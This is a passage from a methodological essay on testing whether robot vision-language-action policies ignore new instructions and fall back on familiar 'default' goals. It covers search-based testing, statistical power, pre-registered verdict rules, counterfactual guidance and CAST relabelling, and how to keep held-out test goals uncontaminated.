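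Q-DEG runs the policy four times in each scene and scores the share of failures, but gives a score of zero if all four runs fail. This suits its purpose of collecting successful runs for further training, but a test for default-goal collapse would discard the clearest cases. A scene in which the robot takes the wrong object 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of producing four failures and so scoring zero. Using a scripted controller to check that the task is feasible would avoid this.

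Neither search creates a conflict between the request and the default goal, because both use tasks from training. Q-DEG might expose a robot that reaches for an object's old location, but a robot that ignores its instruction would still do the right task. To search for collapse, an evaluator could have a model like GPT-4o propose requests for other objects in view, use a program like Q-DEG to rearrange the scene, and check the success conditions of every task.

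### Asking a language model for likely failures

A language model can also suggest which default goals to look for. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 runs of a maze agent that had trained with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, and asked how this training might lead the agent to the wrong goal in other mazes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then placed the cheese at random and trained the agent further using GPT-4 Turbo's preferences between pairs of runs.

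The 80% figure is promising but hard to generalize from. The maze was already a published example of goal misgeneralization, so GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included descriptions of it. The model also suggested other flaws, which Nait El Barj and Sautory did not pursue, so it's unclear how many of its suggestions would have been false alarms. False alarms matter less in a search, because running the agent shows which suggestions are right.

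### Interpreting what a search finds

The share of failures in a search is not the agent's failure rate, because the search looks for failures on purpose. Uesato and colleagues show how to correct for this if the evaluator knows how often the search picks each kind of case. They give each failure a weight:

weight = how often the case occurs in normal use / how often the search picks it.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes. Suppose cluttered tables make up 1% of normal use, but a search runs 50 of its 100 episodes on them. The agent fails in 40 of those and in none of the other 50. The raw failure rate is 40%, but each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 40 × 0.02 / 100, or 0.8%.

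With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the standing agent's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. But the correction requires a known distribution of normal use. For held-out goals there usually isn't one, so the evaluator has to choose a distribution and report it with the result. It is also hard to determine how likely a search was to pick a given case when the search edits its own best finds, as level editing does.

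Finding no failures is weak evidence that there are none. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the standing agent, and 36 had never fallen after 500,000 episodes of random testing. Their guided search quickly exposed the weaker ones. A guided search can also miss failures if its edits can't produce them or if its score steers it away from them, as in the keys and chests example. A report of no failures should therefore include what the search could change, how it scored episodes and how many it ran. Running the same search on an agent known to collapse helps check that the search can find the problem.

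A single discovered failure may also be due to luck. Suppose an agent fails in 30% of episodes in every scene, and a search runs it four times in each of 1,000 scenes. The agent will fail all four times in about eight scenes (0.3⁴ = 0.0081), and the search will rank those as the worst, although they are no harder than the rest. The evaluator should rerun each discovered case with new random seeds and count only the new runs. The rerun should include the controls for inability, because a search can find an object that the robot cannot grip just as easily as a goal that the robot ignores.

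## How many trials are enough, and when a remedy has worked

An evaluator who runs one agent 50 times on one held-out goal learns fairly precisely how that agent handles that goal, but learns little about other held-out goals and even less about a second agent from the same training procedure. Before choosing a number of trials, the evaluator has to decide whether the conclusion is about this goal, new goals in general, or agents trained this way.

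### How much a run of failures rules out

If a robot never pursues the requested goal in 20 episodes, its true faithful rate could still be as high as 14%. An agent with a faithful rate of p goes 20 episodes without a faithful one with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which doesn't fall to 5% until

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

If no episode is faithful, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of faithful episodes falls below 5% after 59 episodes and below 1% after 299.

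*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. The 95% interval for N trials is about ±1/√N, which is ±10 percentage points for 100 trials and ±4.5 for 500.

Both calculations assume independent episodes, but episodes with the same goal tend to turn out alike. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes with the same goal, and m the number of episodes per goal. For a conclusion about new goals in general, N episodes then carry about as much information as

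N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table assumes ρ = 0.3.

| Held-out goals | Episodes per goal | Total episodes | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 32 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 33 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 |

Running ten times as many episodes on the same ten goals adds almost no information, while spreading 500 episodes over 100 goals multiplies the information by seven.

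An evaluator can estimate ρ by dividing the variance in true success rates across goals by p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of the goals and never on the rest, the variance is 0.16, p(1 − p) is 0.24, and ρ is 0.67. Hou and Zhao's success rates for new objects covered the same range, so a ρ of 0.3 is not an extreme assumption.

Starting positions cause the same problem. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two policies each fold a T-shirt five times from each of five starting arrangements. One succeeded in 18 of 25 trials and the other in 20. For both policies, all the failures came from the same two arrangements. Testing one policy mostly from those two and the other mostly from the three easier ones could have produced a large but meaningless difference in success rates.

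### Several agents from the same training

Identical training procedures can produce very different agents. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) used each of two algorithms to train 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the agents trained with one algorithm failed, and their scores fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

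A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show how much agents differ, because it narrows as more agents are tested, however much their results vary. An average faithful rate of 50% could come from agents that all follow the request only some of the time, or from a group in which half always follow it and half never do. The evaluator should list each agent's result. Even if all five agents tested collapse, the 95% upper bound on the share of agents that would not is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

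Tanaka and Mahmood found much less variation in networks that learned to classify images from labelled examples. Most VLAs also learn from examples, by imitating demonstrations, so they might vary less than agents trained by reinforcement. But Ruis and colleagues' baseline learned from demonstrations too, and its accuracy on yellow squares varied widely between training runs, so stable scores on familiar goals don't guarantee stable behaviour on held-out ones.

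Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting intervals calculated with a *bootstrap*. A program randomly samples from the completed training runs, with replacement, calculates the sample's average, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those averages. The intervals in the paper were too narrow when calculated from only three runs.

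Their method draws new runs within each task but keeps the set of tasks fixed, so its intervals apply only to those tasks. To support a conclusion about new goals, the program should also draw the goals at random. If all the agents started from the same pretrained model, the conclusion covers only fine-tuning from that model.

### Comparing matched runs

A goal swap produces pairs of runs from the same starting state, and so does a test of an agent with and without a remedy. Suppose an evaluator tests a remedy from 40 states, with these invented results:

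| | Succeeds with the remedy | Fails with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 3 | 2 |
| Fails without it | 9 | 26 |

The success rate rises from 5 in 40 to 12 in 40. Only the 11 states where the outcomes differ can show which version is better. If the remedy made no difference, each of those 11 would be equally likely to favour either version, and the probability that nine or more favour the remedy would be 67/2,048, or 3.3%. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 6.5%, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

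This calculation again treats the pairs as independent. If the pairs share only a few goals, the evaluator should calculate the change in success for each goal and treat those changes as the sample. A remedy that helps with nine goals out of ten has better support than one whose extra successes all come from a single goal.

Testing many goals separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 goals and a 5% error rate for each, an evaluator has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and the remedy does nothing. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25% for each goal. Snyder and colleagues used it to compare two policies on three tasks, allowing a 1% error rate for each task and therefore at most 3% overall.

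### Fixing the default and the verdict in advance

Choosing the default goal after seeing the results is also a kind of multiple testing. Suppose a robot makes 12 wrong grasps, choosing at random among four objects. An object named beforehand has about a 5% chance of accounting for at least half of them, but the chance that any of the four does is about 22%. An evaluator who names the default afterwards will therefore find a false preference about four times as often as one who names it beforehand.

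The evaluator should also write down the verdict rule. One possible rule is:

- Default-goal collapse, if the whole 95% interval for the default rate lies above 50% and the agent completes at least 80% of the matched control episodes.
- Faithful pursuit, if the whole interval for the faithful rate lies above 50%.
- Undecided in all other cases.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them prevents the evaluator from moving them to suit the result. "Undecided" matters because a small study often can't support either verdict. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a statistically insignificant difference doesn't show there is no effect.

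The criteria for success should also be set before the trials begin. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, then hesitated and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three researchers watching called the trial a failure, and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria beforehand and that someone else score the trials.

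They also recommend alternating between the policies within one session, without telling the scorer which is running. One of their shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the arrangements. After someone reorganized the lab, it failed all eight trials from the same four arrangements. If the researchers had tested a remedy only after the reorganization, they could have blamed the remedy for a drop it didn't cause.

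### Deciding when to stop

If an evaluator runs 50 trials, looks at the result, and adds 50 more when it is inconclusive, an ordinary significance test will produce too many false findings, because each look adds another chance of one. Snyder and colleagues simulated an evaluator who repeated a standard test as trials accumulated, and the rate of false findings exceeded the permitted 5%.

The STEP method lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and a permitted error rate. A program then calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping at each check, while keeping the total chance of a false finding within the permitted rate.

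How many trials STEP saves depends on the size of the difference. In a towel-folding test, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP could have stopped after 19. In another test, two conditions had success rates of 59% and 68% over 100 trials each, and no method could show which was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a real difference of that size would take about 500 trials per condition.

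STEP also assumes independent trials. The towel test used five starting arrangements ten times each, so its result applies mainly to those five. An evaluator who wants a result that applies to new goals should draw a goal at random from a large set for each pair of trials.

### Counterfactual action guidance

*Counterfactual action guidance*, which Fang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for default-goal collapse, shows why evaluators need more than one score. At each decision, the system calculates one movement with the instruction, a_cond, and one without it, a_uncond, from the same image. It then sends the robot

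a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

With ω = 0 the robot ignores the instruction, and with ω = 1 it behaves as before. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference the instruction makes. *DeRail*'s steering works similarly but compares the requested instruction with instructions for nearby tasks.

The uninstructed movement can come from the same policy given a blank instruction, which needs no extra training, or from a second policy trained without language. The table shows LIBERO-CF results for the second option, in per cent, before and after guidance.

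| Policy | Completed requested task | Completed original task | Touched requested object | Touched original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 13.2 → 21.7 | 60.9 → 36.2 | 30.8 → 46.3 | 65.6 → 52.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 → 17.1 | 39.3 → 31.1 | 37.3 → 41.0 | 56.1 → 51.6 |
| pi-0 | 9.6 → 10.4 | 45.0 → 25.8 | 28.8 → 37.3 | 63.0 → 52.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 → 2.1 | 78.6 → 41.0 | 4.7 → 11.3 | 83.6 → 65.4 |

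For pi-0.5, guidance did much of what a remedy should do. The robot completed the original task less often, and it completed the requested task more often in all four suites.

OpenVLA-OFT's default rate fell even further, by 37.6 points, but its success at the requested task rose by only 1.7 points. At least 57% of its episodes now ended with neither task complete. Nearly all the gain came from CF-Spatial, where success rose from 1.1% to 7.9%. In the other three suites, success never exceeded 0.4%.

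A robot can therefore collapse less often without pursuing the new goal more faithfully. If it were switched off, for example, its default rate would be zero. The formula shows how guidance can weaken the old habit without producing the new behaviour. Suppose the uninstructed movement is 4 cm left, towards the familiar object, and the instruction changes it to 3 cm left. With ω = 3, the movement becomes 1 cm left. The arm approaches the familiar object more slowly, but it doesn't move towards the requested one until ω exceeds 4.

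The contact rates suggest that guidance also disrupted the old task. Assuming every completion involved a touch, before guidance OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 94% of the episodes in which it touched that task's object, and afterwards in 63%. The arm may have become less accurate, as it does under excessive guidance, or it may have started the old task and then abandoned it.

Guidance did redirect the robot in some episodes that it couldn't finish. With guidance, pi-0 touched the requested object 8.5 percentage points more often but completed the task only 0.8 points more often. This is some evidence that it pursued the requested goal more faithfully but lacked the skill to complete the task.

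The two completion rates can also rise together. With the training-free version, X-VLA's success rate rose from 13.8% to 19.5% on the requested task and from 39.3% to 42.6% on the original task. Fang and colleagues write that guidance reduced success on the original task, but their table contradicts this.

Each policy ran 2,500 episodes, but on only 50 tasks, so a confidence interval for the improvement should be calculated from the 50 changes in success rate, one per task. The results also cover only one trained version of each policy, so they don't establish how guidance would affect other versions.

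A test of a remedy should also include familiar goals, in case the remedy makes the agent worse at them. In four of the scenes on the physical robot, pi-0.5 completed the familiar task in 34 of 40 trials without guidance and 36 of 40 with it. But when the goal was the left-hand cup, pi-0.5 still went to the middle cup in seven of ten trials with guidance, compared with eight without it.

A plausible remedy can also make things worse. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0.5 with some instructions randomly removed, a common way to prepare image generators for this kind of guidance. On CF-Spatial, the fine-tuned model with guidance completed the requested task in 3.7% of episodes and the original task in 86.5%. The ordinary policy without guidance completed the requested task in 24.4%.

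### Adding counterfactual labels to the training data

*CAST* changes the training data instead. For navigation, a program divides recorded robot journeys into short segments such as "turn left" or "go forward". At the boundaries between segments, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed, along with a matching simple command. A separate policy, trained on simple commands, generates the movements for that command. The same picture then appears in training with several instructions and several movements.

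The argument for this complements Lian and colleagues' upper limit on the information that instruction and action share. Let v be the picture, ℓ the instruction, a the action and c the simple command. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v).

The right-hand side is large if a picture comes with many different commands and the instruction determines which one applies. With four equally common commands, for example, it is 2 bits. A large value means that the instruction helps predict the action in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will use the instruction.

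Eleven people judged 220 of the generated labels and found about 70% of them correct. The extra labels still improved performance. On 27 navigation instructions, tried five times each, the policy trained with them succeeded in 68 of 135 trials, compared with 23 for the policy trained without them. That is a gain of 33 percentage points, more than the 27% that *CAST* reports.

Success rose for 23 of the 27 instructions and fell for the other four. If each instruction were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tests. But the policy with the extra labels did worse at going to the left or right of a pillar, succeeding in 2 of 10 trials, while the other policy succeeded in all 10.

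The evidence from the robot arm is weaker. With distractors on the table, the counts for the six tasks add up to 32 successes in 60 trials with the extra labels and 19 without them. The printed total with the labels is 35. One task, putting a mushroom in a pot, accounts for 8 of the 13 additional successes. Five of the six tasks improved, but at least five would improve by chance about 11% of the time.

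Without distractors, the same policies succeeded in 35 and 32 of 60 trials. The larger difference in crowded scenes suggests that the extra labels improved the choice of object more than the movements. The researchers didn't report how often each policy completed a default goal, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from less collapse. They also trained only one policy per condition, so part of the difference could come from chance variation in training.

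### Keeping held-out goals held out

A published conflict test becomes less useful as developers use it, most directly when they train on its tasks. Fang and colleagues' training experiment showed how few demonstrations that can take. If a developer adds demonstrations for all 50 LIBERO-CF tasks, the test's held-out pairings become familiar ones. The robot may then pass by learning 50 more instructions and movements, and still fail on a new task.

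Automatic labelling can accidentally add test goals to the training data. For the robot arm, *CAST* generated 500,000 instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings. Some could easily match a test request, so the evaluator has to include the generated labels when counting training goals.

Developers can also overfit without training on the test, by choosing settings that happen to score well on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a useless remedy, with 100 independent episodes each, on an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 27% on average. On new episodes, that version's expected score would be 20%. A version that works on the published goals but no others would still score well on new episodes with those goals, so detecting the problem requires new goals.

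Fang and colleagues chose the value of ω that gave the best performance for each policy, and they don't mention using separate tasks to choose it. Since they tuned only one number per policy, the resulting bias is probably small. A developer who tunes the training data, the network and the stopping point on the same 50 tasks has many more opportunities to overfit to those tasks. Agarwal and colleagues give an Atari example in which reporting the best score during training instead of the final one changed results by more than the real difference between algorithms.

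An evaluator can keep a fresh set in the following way:

1. Write a program that generates feasible pairings of scenes and requests, and divide them into a development set and a final set. Divide by pairing, not by episode, so that no pairing appears in both. For a claim about new objects or layouts, keep those separate too.
2. Choose all settings on the development set. Record the default goals, the verdict rule and the number of trials before opening the final set.
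3. Run the final set once, with the original agent and the remedy side by side. If the result leads to another change in the remedy, move those pairings to the development set and generate new ones.
4. Keep the final pairings out of public datasets until the evaluation is over, and search the training data for them.

A lower score on the fresh goals doesn't by itself prove overfitting, because those goals may be harder than the published ones. To check whether they are, the evaluator can run an older agent on both sets, provided nobody tuned it on either. If the older agent scores 20% on both, but the new one scores 60% on the published goals and 25% on the fresh ones, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the published test.
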